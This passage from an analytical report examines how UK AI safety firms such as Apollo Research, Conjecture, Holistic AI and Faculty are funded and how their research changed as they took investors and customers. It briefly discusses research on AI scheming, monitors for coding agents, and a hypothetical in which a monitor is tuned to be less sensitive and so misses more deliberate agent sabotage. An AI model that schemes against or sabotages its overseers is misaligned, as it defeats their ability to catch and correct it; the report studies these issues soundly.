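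This is frontier safety research, and it is close to what Apollo now sells. If any of the grant-funded work went into Watcher, the same project was both research and product development. A grant from this fund also doesn't make Apollo independent of the industry it examines, because companies in that industry founded the Forum.

Watcher will probably attract a different kind of customer, ordinary companies whose programmers use AI agents. Apollo's job adverts mention renewals, so the company expects subscription income, but the adverts don't name any clients. Investors also put money into Apollo in 2026.

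Two searches for British contract notices found none that names Apollo, but the government may still have paid the firm. AISI buys some of its outside evaluations through an intermediary, and officials can be very slow to publish notices. One AISI contract that began in October 2024 did not appear on the register until October 2025, six months after it ended.

All the identifiable outside money for Apollo's evaluations and scheming research is therefore for work on frontier models. No source gives a total to compare it with, so its share can't be calculated, but that share will fall if Watcher sells well.

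### AISI as a buyer of research

AISI wants more firms to do this work. In a January notice (Contracts Finder, 2025), it said it was "seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by paying a series of partners to help develop evaluations of frontier systems. It wanted a "Strategic Business Partner" to support this work with "flexibility and pace".

The contract that AISI published a year late was for running a fund to buy evaluations from outsiders. It was worth £2.3 million and lasted from October 2024 to March 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025). AISI wanted to "massively increase" its stock of tests for dangerous capabilities. It was also researching whether models comply with harmful requests and how people get past their refusals. Any of the six firms could have received money from the fund, but the notice does not list the recipients.

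The largest AISI research contract found for this report went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation that is not one of the six firms. In July 2025 AISI chose it as its partner for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. The contract was worth £5 million, nearly three times the combined value of Faculty's three safety contracts. DSIT's study of the assurance market left out research organisations, so the official account of the industry could omit contracts like this one, even though they pay for frontier safety research.

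Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized enterprises. Less than two years earlier, DSIT had said that only Faculty could do the safety research it needed. The contracts covered different work, and bidding doesn't prove competence, but by 2025 at least 18 organisations thought they could do frontier evaluations for the government. AISI weighted quality at 70% and price at 20% when choosing between them, which should favour firms with research experience over those that can run a standard test cheaply.

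### Grants for new methods

The government uses contracts to buy what it has decided it needs, and grants to fund questions that researchers propose. None of the six firms is among the 20 winners of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) systemic safety grants, which were worth up to £200,000 each. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists a university first on 17 of the 20 projects. A few companies won grants, including Newtons Tree, whose project is about overseeing language models in clinics. The subjects also differed from the six firms' work. Many concerned the effects of AI on workplaces, courts and infrastructure, though an Oxford project on testing and certifying AI agents would have suited an assurance firm well. AISI received more than 300 applications, but it is unknown whether any came from the six firms.

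AISI has two further grant programmes that could suit firms like Apollo. On Contracts Finder (2025), it says the Challenge Fund pays experts around the world to work on gaps in AISI's research priorities, and small companies are eligible. The Alignment Project is larger. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the project's first round divided £27 million among 60 teams in eight countries, from over 800 applications. The average of £450,000 each is enough to fund a small group for a year or two. It is unclear whether any of the six firms won money from either programme.

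DSIT's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is the grant scheme designed specifically for assurance. DSIT announced it in September 2025 to support research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, with an emphasis on highly capable AI. The first round was due in spring 2026. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies last updated on 28 July, lists the fund as active but shows no awards. A separate search for winners found none. DSIT may have made awards without much publicity, or the round may have been delayed.

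The fund concentrates on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy and is meant to complement AISI's work on the risks of advanced AI. DSIT is also considering using it to test new kinds of assurance in its AI Adoption Hubs, and the OECD classifies it as support for the spread of AI in firms. Most of the money will therefore probably go to applied assurance research, such as better ways to test AI in a factory or a bank, and less to frontier safety research. Firms like Advai, Mindgard and Holistic AI seem at least as well placed as Apollo to win funding.

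DSIT also plans to spend almost as much on a public laboratory. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes a direct award of £10.5 million, before VAT, to the National Physical Laboratory for a centre that will run from April 2026 to March 2030. Its staff will research how to measure the performance of AI systems, particularly highly capable ones. They will also help companies develop and check new assurance products, so assurance firms may get better methods from the centre without paying for the research themselves.

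## How four firms changed as they grew

The histories of Apollo Research, Conjecture, Holistic AI and Faculty help show what happened to a firm's research once it had customers or investors. Contracts and job adverts can't show this because they mostly describe a firm at one moment. However, much of the evidence for these histories comes from the firms' own announcements, and companies tend to present every change as progress.

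### Apollo Research, from donors to investors

Apollo Research (2023) set out to detect deception in AI models, meaning cases where a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. Its starting team of eight researchers and engineers divided their agenda between interpretability and tests of models' behaviour. They also wanted from the beginning to serve as an outside auditor for frontier developers, so Apollo's later work for OpenAI and Anthropic was part of the original plan, which did not include a software product.

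Apollo's first money came from donors. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, whose UK arm later won AISI's £5 million research contract. At launch, the founders thought they could use another $4 million to $6 million, and within a week they raised the estimate to between $7 million and $10 million. An appeal from the same year, Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, puts the annual cost of one technical employee at $150,000 to $250,000, including computing. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo $2,178,700, according to its *Apollo Research General Support*. At Apollo's estimated costs, the grant would cover nine to 14 technical staff for a year.

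In about eight months to May 2024, Apollo grew from seven full-time staff to 15. Apollo Research (2024) reported money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. It also said that AISI had contracted it to develop tests for deception, so the British government did hire the firm, although no contract notice for the work has turned up. The interpretability team had published three papers that were not among the nine counted earlier in this report, so that count is too low.

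Apollo reported in its first-year review that its leaders had spent much more time on fundraising than they expected, which left less time for research. It also said it had lost good candidates to industry because it couldn't make offers quickly or match the salaries. Apollo therefore had reason to look for another source of income well before it had anything to sell to ordinary companies.

### Apollo's new company

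In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation. It argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It also expects frontier AI safety to become a large market. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, has argued at greater length for safety products.

The new company has a separate product team, which turns research into tools for customers. To pay for it, Apollo raised a seed round (a start-up's first substantial investment) led by the venture firm 50Y. Apollo named nine other investors, including Juniper Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, and said the round was oversubscribed, but did not disclose the amount. Donors still pay for part of the governance work and some of the research. The two sources of money therefore have different purposes,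 at least officially, and if research has grown since January, the investors may not have paid for it.

Donors had paid for the non-profit's work, so the new company could not simply take it over. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the company bought it at that price. The non-profit's future was still undecided in January, but Apollo said the non-profit's remaining funds would go to work that fits its mission, such as building up the field of evaluations.

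To protect that mission, Apollo reserved the third board seat, and the sixth once the board is that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. Their mandate allows them to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who was already one of Apollo's three official advisers in 2024.

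The board had three seats in January, so Kokotajlo had one vote in three. On a board of six, the mission directors would have two votes, still a third, and on a board of four or five they would have less than a third. Apollo doesn't describe any veto for them, so the other directors could presumably outvote them. The seats guarantee that someone on the board is free to argue for the mission without worrying about returns to investors. This protection is real but limited, and Apollo said it was still working on others.

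### Apollo's research after the change

On 17 February, four weeks after the announcement, Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced Watcher, the tool for monitoring coding agents. Watcher can block an agent's unwanted actions as they happen or steer the agent back to its task, and it helps companies study past failures. The case for it is that people can't check every line of code once an organisation runs hundreds of agents.

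Apollo Research's monitoring team includes researchers and product staff. According to the company, the researchers build monitors, the product staff turn them into something customers can use, and experience with customers informs the research. Apollo also promises to publish its findings so that frontier developers can improve their own monitoring. If this works as described, product revenue and research will be hard to separate, since Apollo could publish a paper on a monitor and also sell it.

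Apollo's research has changed subject at least twice. Interpretability was half the original agenda, but Apollo had stopped hiring for it by October 2025. By May 2026 the study of how scheming arises had replaced evaluations as the first priority. The researchers now want to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. In particular, they are testing whether misalignment gets worse as developers train models by reinforcement learning on longer tasks. Companies that want to supervise their coding agents are not obvious buyers of this research.

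Apollo's research has probably also grown. It had about 35 people in London around June 2026 and nine on its product team in August, which leaves roughly 26 outside the product team, compared with a total staff of 15 in 2024. Some of the 26 work on governance, security or administration, so this is only a rough sign, but the product does not appear to have replaced the research.

Apollo Research planned to open an office in Washington in June 2026, citing interest from the US government. It has also called for the kind of outside evaluation it does to cover training runs as well as finished models. A rule requiring this would help researchers see how scheming develops and would also bring Apollo more work.

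### Conjecture's investors and first agenda

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London to expand alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a collective that built open language models. The firm had investors from the start. Conjecture (2022) listed backers including the software executive Nat Friedman, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

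The founders gave two reasons for choosing a for-profit company with products. Investment would let them grow quickly, and appealing to many investors would let them pick those who supported the mission. They would then be able to offer researchers secure jobs for the years a new idea might take to develop. The founders kept complete control of the company, whereas Apollo later reserved board seats for outsiders.

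Conjecture began with a broad agenda. It wanted to study language models as simulators of many different characters rather than as agents with goals of their own. It also planned to develop interpretability methods that would work on models with billions of parameters, write a history of ideas about alignment, and run an incubator for independent researchers. It kept its work private by default because it feared that publishing could help others build dangerous systems. Apollo took a similar approach to its interpretability work for its first six months, and later doubted that secrecy had been worth the lost feedback. Either firm may therefore have been doing research during periods when it published little.

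### The dispute over Conjecture

In 2023 two anonymous critics from the alignment community published a long review of the company. They judged most of its public research below the standard of a workshop paper, saying it left assumptions unstated and often cherry-picked evidence. They also thought the company had hired too fast, growing to at least 22 people on about $10 million of mostly commercial investment before it had a promising result.

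The critics argued that many of Conjecture's investors seemed to have little interest in alignment and so would press for profits. If Conjecture found a good product, a rival could copy it using a better model. Conjecture would then have to train frontier models itself, adding to a race it wanted to slow, or buy access from the companies in that race. The critics recommended a rule giving an independent board voting control once the company reached a certain value or met some other condition.

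Conjecture's leaders called the review a hit piece. They said it attacked strategies they had already dropped and relied on private conversations they could not answer. They agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already admitted this publicly. But they thought the critics were blaming the wrong company, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to build superintelligence by choice and not because investors demanded it.

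A defender of the company argued more convincingly that Conjecture was deliberately trying many long shots, most of which would fail, and publishing early notes that it was unfair to judge as finished papers. The critics asked what else anyone could judge the company by after $10 million. That is a reasonable reply from people advising donors, but it does not show that investment made the research worse, because Conjecture never had a period without investors to compare it with.

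### Conjecture's products

The company's first product was Verbalize, a transcription tool released in early 2023, which had little to do with alignment. By then its research had moved to "cognitive emulation", and several interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, had left after the change. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) described "many months of dead ends" before the company fully committed to the new approach. It had 20 staff and was working with its first enterprise customers.

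Cognitive emulation means building AI systems out of small steps that resemble human reasoning. Developers break a task into basic operations, use ordinary software and a language model together to perform each one reliably, and join the operations. Reliability matters because errors accumulate. If each step works 99% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of 100 only about 37%. Leahy claimed that Conjecture's building blocks would work with perfect accuracy but published no test results with the claim.

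Leahy distinguished between control, which means getting a system to do exactly what people tell it, and the much harder problem of alignment, which means getting it to want what they want. Conjecture had chosen control, which was narrower than its original subject and easier to sell because, as Leahy pointed out, businesses want software that follows instructions. The work could still have counted as frontier safety research if Conjecture had published methods that other people could test.

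In December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) still warned that AI on its current path could end in catastrophe. The same month, Conjecture published tutorials on making simple games with Tactics, its tool for programming with language models. On its *Tactics* page in August 2025, Conjecture was advertising for partners and promising users that they could review every step of an automated process.

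It is unclear what Conjecture does now; it may have wound down, or it may be working quietly for a few clients. A copy of its website saved in July 2026 lists no articles after December 2024. Connor Leahy was its chief executive until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, according to his Wikipedia article. There is no sign that Conjecture trained frontier models, as its critics feared it might. It published less research as it turned to products, but its leaders were already disappointed with the research before the enterprise customers arrived.

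### Holistic AI's five risks

Holistic AI's founders came from academic research, though not from research on frontier models. Adriano Koshiyama, a computer scientist, and Emre Kazim, who has a doctorate in philosophy, met at University College London in 2018, according to the International Curators Forum's *Emre Kazim*. They founded the company in 2020. Holistic AI says its original purpose was to provide governance that could keep up with AI's speed and complexity, so its governance platform was a natural result of that purpose.

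Holistic AI's early funding is poorly documented. An online directory lists Tola Capital, Mozilla Ventures and Premji Invest among the company's investors and puts it at the seed stage, but gives no dates or amounts. Such directories are often out of date. This one gives London as the headquarters, while AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives California.

A piece of the founders' academic work on what to check in an algorithm became the columns of a dashboard. The OECD's *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform*, an entry in a catalogue of tools that the OECD does not vet, traces the platform's five criteria to a 2021 paper by Koshiyama and colleagues. These are the same five risks, from bias to explainability, that the company was offering to audit in 2023.

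The company later extended the platform to language models with a module called Safeguard. Staff test a model on academic and in-house test sets, use hostile prompts to try to make it fail, and have people review what it writes. They can also train the model further on better data. The service also checks the client's procedures against the EU AI Act or the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Some of this is technical work that did not exist when the founders wrote their paper, and the in-house test sets could be useful applied research if the company released them.

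By September 2026 the company's listed services also included finding "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's knowledge. AI Magazine reports that the company names Unilever, Siemens and Starling Bank as users on its website, though its account of its own origins names none. A multinational or a bank has much more reason to pay for a full list of its AI tools than for a new theory of risk.

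Without knowing how Holistic AI's staff spend their time, it is impossible to say whether the firm does more or less research than in 2021. The subject of its research has shifted from algorithms in general to language models and agents. The purpose also seems to have moved from working out which risks should be measured to measuring them for clients, a change that good research can undergo without being abandoned.

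### Faculty inside Accenture

Faculty started in 2014 and sold AI consulting to companies and public bodies. Its earliest known contract for frontier safety research dates from September 2023. It is unclear who first invested in Faculty, but it was already an established business when the government hired it for safety research, so the usual worry about a research group drifting towards commerce hardly applies.

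Accenture announced its purchase of Faculty in January 2026 and completed it in March. The price is not public. More than 400 employees were to move to Accenture, according to ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption*, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer. The two companies had worked together since 2023, when Accenture became the preferred partner for installing Faculty's software.

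That software explains much of Accenture's interest. It is called Frontier but has nothing to do with testing frontier models. It combines a client's data, AI models and business processes to help managers make decisions, and Accenture planned to build it into its main products. Warner said that safe AI had always been Faculty's vision and that the company meant to keep its focus on safety, though a departing chief executive would be expected to say so.

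The job adverts are better evidence. Faculty was still recruiting frontier safety researchers in July and September 2026, four and six months after its sale to Accenture went through. So Accenture had not closed the safety team, and at least some of the team's research was still about frontier models. The adverts don't show whether the team had grown or was replacing people who had left.

The sale may affect Faculty's independence more than the amount of research it produces. Accenture makes money by helping companies adopt AI, and Faculty's safety team tests models that those companies may use. A worrying result could now hurt Accenture's business. Faculty already had this conflict of interest, since most of its income came from building AI systems, but the sums at stake inside Accenture are much larger. Nothing suggests that Accenture has interfered with a test.

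The purchase also means that few of these firms are simply British. Apollo is a US company with most of its staff in London, Holistic AI lists its headquarters in California, and Faculty belongs to a multinational. Conjecture is the exception, if it is still operating. Faculty's and Apollo's vacancies suggest that the research can stay in London, but an official count of British assurance firms could include all of it or none of it, depending on the count's ownership rule.

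### Why the order of events doesn't settle the cause

The dates don't strongly support treating Conjecture as proof that investment drives out research, or Apollo as proof that investment lets research grow.

| Firm | Money | Change in research |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Two commercial contracts by May 2024; seed round announced January 2026 | No longer hiring for interpretability by October 2025; science of scheming ahead of evaluations by May 2026 |
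| Conjecture | Venture capital by April 2022; enterprise customers by February 2024 | Interpretability gave way to cognitive emulation around the end of 2022 |
| Holistic AI | Investors, dates unknown | Criteria from 2021 still in use, later extended to language models |
| Faculty | Clients since 2014; sale completed March 2026 | Frontier safety contracts from 2023; still recruiting researchers in September 2026 |

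Apollo turned away from interpretability before it announced the seed round. It introduced Watcher only four weeks after the announcement, so staff must have started building it earlier. These dates are consistent with two explanations. Research on monitoring may have attracted the investors, or Apollo's leaders may have expected to raise money and changed their plans in advance, in which case the expected investment did influence the research.

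Other changes in the same years could each have led a firm to a new subject. Companies began letting AI agents write code, the government created AISI, and FTX's collapse removed a large source of money for safety research. Apollo gives a scientific reason for part of its own shift: real examples of models reasoning about their overseers have only recently become available to study. A non-profit with no investors might well have made the same choice.

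Showing that the money caused these changes would require knowing what each firm would have done without it. The four firms can't serve as comparisons for one another, because they differed in purpose, size and customers from the beginning. With only four such different firms, a reader could find a case to support almost any theory about funding.

The comparison also leaves out failed firms, which could distort it badly. Suppose that 20 start-ups take investment to do safety research. Ten find customers and expand their research, and the other ten run out of money and close. Someone who later studies only the survivors will find that research grew at every firm, although half of the original group no longer do any. The error can also run the other way. If firms that drop research for compliance work are more likely to survive, commercial pressure will seem to change every firm, because the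 ones that refused to change and closed won't be counted. Conjecture is the closest to a failure among the four, and it is visible mainly because its founders were well known.

Grant competitions offer a better test. AISI received more than 300 applications for 20 systemic safety grants, and the applicants just above and just below the cut-off were probably much alike. Following both groups for three years, including any that closed, would give a fair estimate of how a grant affects research. There is no similarly good comparison for money from customers. The four firms could help by publishing how many people worked on research, client projects and products each year, which none has done.

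## Whether compliance revenue can pay for safety research

One defence of compliance work is that it pays for something more valuable. An assurance firm documents a bank's AI tools, the argument runs, and spends the profit on research into severe risks that nobody else would have funded. This is the subsidy claim. It is hard to assess as it stands because it runs together three ways in which selling things might help research:

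- Surplus: a firm has money left over from compliance work and spends it on research.
- Feedback: a firm learns things from its customers' data and complaints that improve its research.
- Investment: investors expect a firm to earn a lot later, and the firm spends some of their money on research now.

A firm can have any of these without the others. Conjecture had investors before it had customers, and a company selling a governance platform could make a healthy surplus without learning anything useful about frontier models.

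### What £4 million of compliance work would buy

A hypothetical firm earns £4 million a year from audits and governance software. After paying for everything except research, it has 10% left, or £400,000. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, that pays for about 2.7 researchers.

That cost is probably too low. Apollo's research jobs in 2026 paid £100,000 to £200,000, and an employer also has to cover payroll taxes, pensions and computing. The table therefore includes a higher figure.

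| Surplus on £4 million | Money for research | Researchers at £150,000 | Researchers at £250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £200,000 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10% | £400,000 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 20% | £800,000 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | £1,200,000 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

Two or three good researchers can write an important paper, so the budget in the 10% row could still be useful. But the firm's other costs come to £3.6 million, and if a client who brings in a tenth of the revenue leaves, the firm will have no money for research until it cuts those costs. Research on how scheming develops may take years, so the firm would need reserves or a second funder to keep the researchers on.

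A larger firm could fund more researchers. Eight, the number on Apollo's evaluations team in February 2026, would cost £1.2 million at the lower rate. A firm with a 10% surplus would need £12 million of revenue to cover that. A tenth of Faculty's £41.73 million turnover would pay for about 28 researchers, but Faculty's net assets fell that year, so it may not have had that much to spare.

Even a firm with a reliable surplus supports the subsidy claim only if several other things are true:

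- The surplus is still there after the firm has updated its product for each new law.
- The owners choose research over hiring salespeople, cutting prices or paying themselves.
- The research concerns severe risks from frontier models, and other people can use it. A better bias test that stays inside the firm's own platform is product development.
- Nobody else would have paid for the work. If a donor would have funded the same researchers, the surplus has only freed the donor's money for something else, which may or may not be safety research.

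The owners' choice to fund research seems the condition most likely to fail. A new salesperson's results appear in next year's accounts, while a researcher's may help rivals as much as the firm. Even an owner who sincerely cares about safety can hire the salesperson now and postpone hiring the researcher until next year, when the firm will be bigger, then make the same decision again.

In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a founder at Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, describes starting to build a company partly to bring in money for hiring safety researchers. Outside cybersecurity and evaluations, the founder found few large markets close to important safety problems. When the piece was written, Coordinal had spent two months moving towards non-profit status, though the founder was still wondering whether a company could work.

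Some evaluators avoid making a surplus from the companies they test. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. METR, an American evaluator, says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. These policies protect the evaluators' independence, but they leave no surplus from testing to pay for research.

There is no evidence that any of the six firms has used profits from compliance work to pay for frontier research. Holistic AI, which seems to depend most on compliance work, doesn't publish its turnover, and no frontier research of its own has turned up. Clients such as AISI have bought frontier research directly from Faculty, so this research needed no subsidy from compliance work.

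### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

*The case for AGI safety products*, by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, gives a better-developed defence of the feedback mechanism, but for safety products rather than compliance. It argues for products that make a profit and also meaningfully increase the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Hobbhahn published it in January 2026 alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a company, so he was also explaining his own decision.

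He lists five suitable fields: evaluations, monitoring and control of AI agents, interpretability, red-teaming, and computer security. He doesn't include governance platforms or audits of hiring tools. His closest example to compliance work is the AI Underwriting Company, which writes standards for frontier AI risks and insures against them. So compliance work might qualify if the standard covered frontier risks, but most of the compliance work British firms now sell concerns ordinary products.

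Hobbhahn says the argument holds only if improving the product for customers also reduces extreme risks. In that case, sales give researchers quick and honest feedback. Otherwise, the company gets pulled "sideways" towards short-term profit. He thinks agent monitoring is the clearest case where the condition holds, but he admitted in January that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

Hobbhahn gives two reasons to expect work for today's customers to carry over to extreme risks. First, the first systems able to automate AI research will probably be larger versions of current ones, so tools for testing and monitoring today's agents should need adapting rather than replacing. He acknowledges that anyone who thinks safety is mainly waiting for a theoretical breakthrough should reject this reason. Second, some everyday problems share a solution with extreme ones. A company that wants to stop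 an agent leaking its files needs a well-calibrated monitor, which engineers could then adapt to look for scheming. Access controls that restrain a dishonest employee would also restrain a misaligned model.

Most compliance services fail this test. When a regulator changes a reporting rule, the customers of a governance platform want a new form, and the firm learns about the law by writing it. When a lender complains about a bias audit, the auditor learns about credit scoring. Access controls are a partial exception, because an audit that persuaded thousands of companies to tighten them might reduce some serious risks. But that benefit would come from the compliance work itself, which would not produce any research.

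Monitoring passes the test more easily, though clients can only complain about failures they notice. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions a day by a client's coding agents and wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 1,000. The client threatens to cancel, so the seller makes the monitor less sensitive. False alarms fall to 100 a day, but the chance of catching deliberate sabotage falls from 90% to 60%. The client gets 900 fewer interruptions a day and, if sabotage is very rare, never finds out that the monitor has become worse at catching it.

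These figures are invented, but Apollo's job advert for a product engineer gives the example of a client annoyed by false alarms. A better monitor could reduce both kinds of error, as Hobbhahn's argument requires. Whether Apollo builds that monitor or just adjusts the threshold will depend on how much it cares about a failure its customers can't see.

Apollo could learn a lot from real cases of customers' agents misbehaving, but the cases may contain a customer's private code. Apollo's researchers could use them internally, with permission, but other safety researchers would have to rely on a summary or an artificial copy.

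### A bigger market and a bigger computing bill

Hobbhahn also expects demand to grow enormously. If AI systems take over more of the economy, the people overseeing them will need tools to keep them safe. He compares this market with IT security, which he puts at about 5–10% of the IT market, but says the share for AI safety tools could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy. The comparison is a reason to expect revenue, but it doesn't show how much of that revenue would go to research rather than sales, support and dividends.

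Hobbhahn's argument about scale is harder to reconcile with the subsidy claim. He expects safety researchers to automate much of their work by having AI systems design, run and improve tests, so progress would depend partly on how much computing the researchers could buy. He estimates that someone could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, though he acknowledges that automated pipelines still need too much human help. The invented compliance firm's £400,000 is roughly $500,000, about 5% of his lower figure. If he is right about computing, an ordinary compliance surplus is far too small to fund the research he thinks matters most.

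Hobbhahn argues that people who care about safety should build profitable products, even if profit-seekers would build them anyway, because a market doesn't solve safety unaided. He thinks founders who worry about extreme risks would make much better safety products than founders who only want to make money, and could set standards for the rest of the industry.

A buyer can't easily tell whether a monitor would catch a rare and serious failure, so they won't pay more for one that would. A founder who cares might do the extra work anyway, but the money for it would have to come from the founder's profit or from a grant.

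Some people in AI safety object to monitoring products even if they work. They argue that an agent that needs constant supervision is expensive to use, so a good monitor makes agents more profitable, which gives developers more money and more reason to build faster. Defenders of monitoring reply that this effect is tiny compared with the work of the hundreds of people at AI companies who improve models full time, and that the safety benefit is larger.

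The defenders are probably right about any single monitor, but their case is less certain for an industry that grew to a tenth of the IT market, because it could only get that big by making AI much easier to deploy. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* extends the complaint to outside testing. It names Apollo, METR and AISI as the most notable evaluators and argues that a project meant to reduce extinction risk ended up helping AI corporations. This objection applies at least as strongly to compliance services, since customers often buy them to get a product past a regulator or a cautious buyer.

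### Drift and secrecy

In 2026, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes made a broader case for safety companies. They concede that markets price safety badly, but they think companies are the best way to get safety tools widely used, because large organisations know how to buy a product but often don't know what to do with a research paper. They compare AI with card payments, which pass through a shop's terminal, a processor, a card network and a bank, each of which can check for fraud. A request to an AI system likewise passes through filters and monitoring software, so outside companies can add protection at several points.

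Both have a stake in the argument. Mawby is building a safety company, and Landes works at BlueDot, a training organisation that runs an incubator for safety start-ups.

Mawby and Landes accept that many companies founded for safety will drift into selling something else. They argue that this drift can be healthy, because researchers living on grants can spend years on the wrong problem, while a company soon discovers the mistake when nobody buys its product. They also think others learn more from a company's bankruptcy than from a research project that everyone ignores.

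This defence is strong for tools but weak for research that has no buyer yet. Conjecture's customers could tell it whether its transcription software was any good, but they could not guide its interpretability research. Companies can use revenue to correct mistaken guesses about what customers want today, whereas a study of scheming is mostly a guess about what everyone will need later. Mawby and Landes acknowledge that plenty of necessary work will never find customers, and they want non-profits to continue it.

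The record of companies drifting from safety is less damning than some critics suggest. In the discussion under *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, one participant claimed that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies building general frontier models. None of the six British firms is known to have trained such a model. Another participant listed Conjecture among the companies that help.

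Another worry is that companies have reason to keep good methods secret. Mawby and Landes reply that the alternative to research that a company keeps private is often no research at all. They also point out that companies sometimes give valuable work away, as Volvo did with its patent on the three-point seat belt.

Their reply assumes that companies bring new people and money into the field. If a researcher leaves a non-profit that publishes everything for a company that publishes half as much, the public gets less research. Apollo Research's product team had three research scientists in August 2026, and it is unclear whether they would otherwise have been doing open research. Companies also keep some findings secret for safety reasons, which would apply to a non-profit too. Apollo says in its published norms that some of its findings could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it shares sensitive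 information with as few people as is practical.

### Money from investors

Investment can be much larger than any surplus, and it arrives before the product has sold. Mawby and Landes put venture capital for AI at about $190 billion in 2025 and note that one start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, which is comparable to what some of the largest funders of AI safety give away in a year. A company that loses one investor can also look for another, while a non-profit may depend on two or three grant-makers who could all change their minds at once.

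Luthien, a safety organisation that is turning from a non-profit into a public benefit corporation, complains that grants move more slowly than the market for coding agents. It had also joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies.

Apollo still had trouble raising money after its first year. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported growing partnerships with AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft, but it was still looking for donors who would commit at least a million dollars a year. The partnerships evidently did not bring in enough money to cover its research.

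Under Apollo Research's 2026 arrangement, investors pay for the product and donors pay for part of the research, which looks quite different from compliance revenue subsidizing research. Apollo says it will keep expanding its research, but it doesn't promise in its announcement that income from the product will pay for it. The rest of the research money may come from the fees developers pay for evaluations.

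Hobbhahn has recommended much the same division for the field. He thinks donors should pay for large projects that mainly produce research, and investors should pay for those with a clear business case. He also suggested that funders support promising teams for six months while they find out which group they belong to. The money would then become either a donation or a stake in the company. This sensible plan assumes that some safety research will never pay for itself.

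Product money could still help Apollo's research indirectly, for instance through shared tools or data from clients who agree to share it. But investors eventually want a return. If Watcher sells poorly, Apollo will have to find new money or cut something. If it sells well, investors will have a say, through their votes, in how Apollo spends the profit. The investment therefore gives Apollo more time to do research, but doesn't settle who will pay for that research in ten years.

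### When the law requires an outside test

If a law requires developers to have outsiders test their frontier models, the fees they pay an assurance firm are compliance revenue, but the testing may also be frontier safety research. In that case, the firm doesn't need to subsidise its research with profits from other compliance work.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched early for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Under the code, testing should also use state-of-the-art methods and include some open-ended work to look for unexpected behaviour.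 This leaves room for research, although the exceptions could reduce the number of paid tests.

The main developments in the United States are at state level, where Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits would give a firm steadier income than tests before each release, but how much research they paid for would depend on what the auditor had to do. A large accountancy firm could do a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own published safety policy, but finding out whether the safeguards in that policy work could require new methods.

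California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. The state's 2026 laws on AI auditors may make audits more credible. But such rules bring auditors revenue only if something else requires or persuades developers to order audits.

Britain has no frontier AI law, so no British statute requires developers to hire Apollo or Faculty. AISI tests models by agreement with the companies. For now, any legal requirement to buy this work has to come from abroad.

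The US government has relied on promises. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies voluntarily pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge doesn't settle who will pay. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised that problem in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), saying the evaluators needed "a viable business model".

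### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most ambitious proposals of 2026 would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch a model during training and question the people building it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this on 12 September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would offer similar access.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an agreement under which Faculty will lead a team that tests Anthropic's models and safeguards and assesses the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture, Faculty's owner, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, several times Faculty's annual turnover before its sale. Accenture describes its $1 billion more broadly as an investment in "AI safety", so embedded evaluation at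 Anthropic may receive only part of it.

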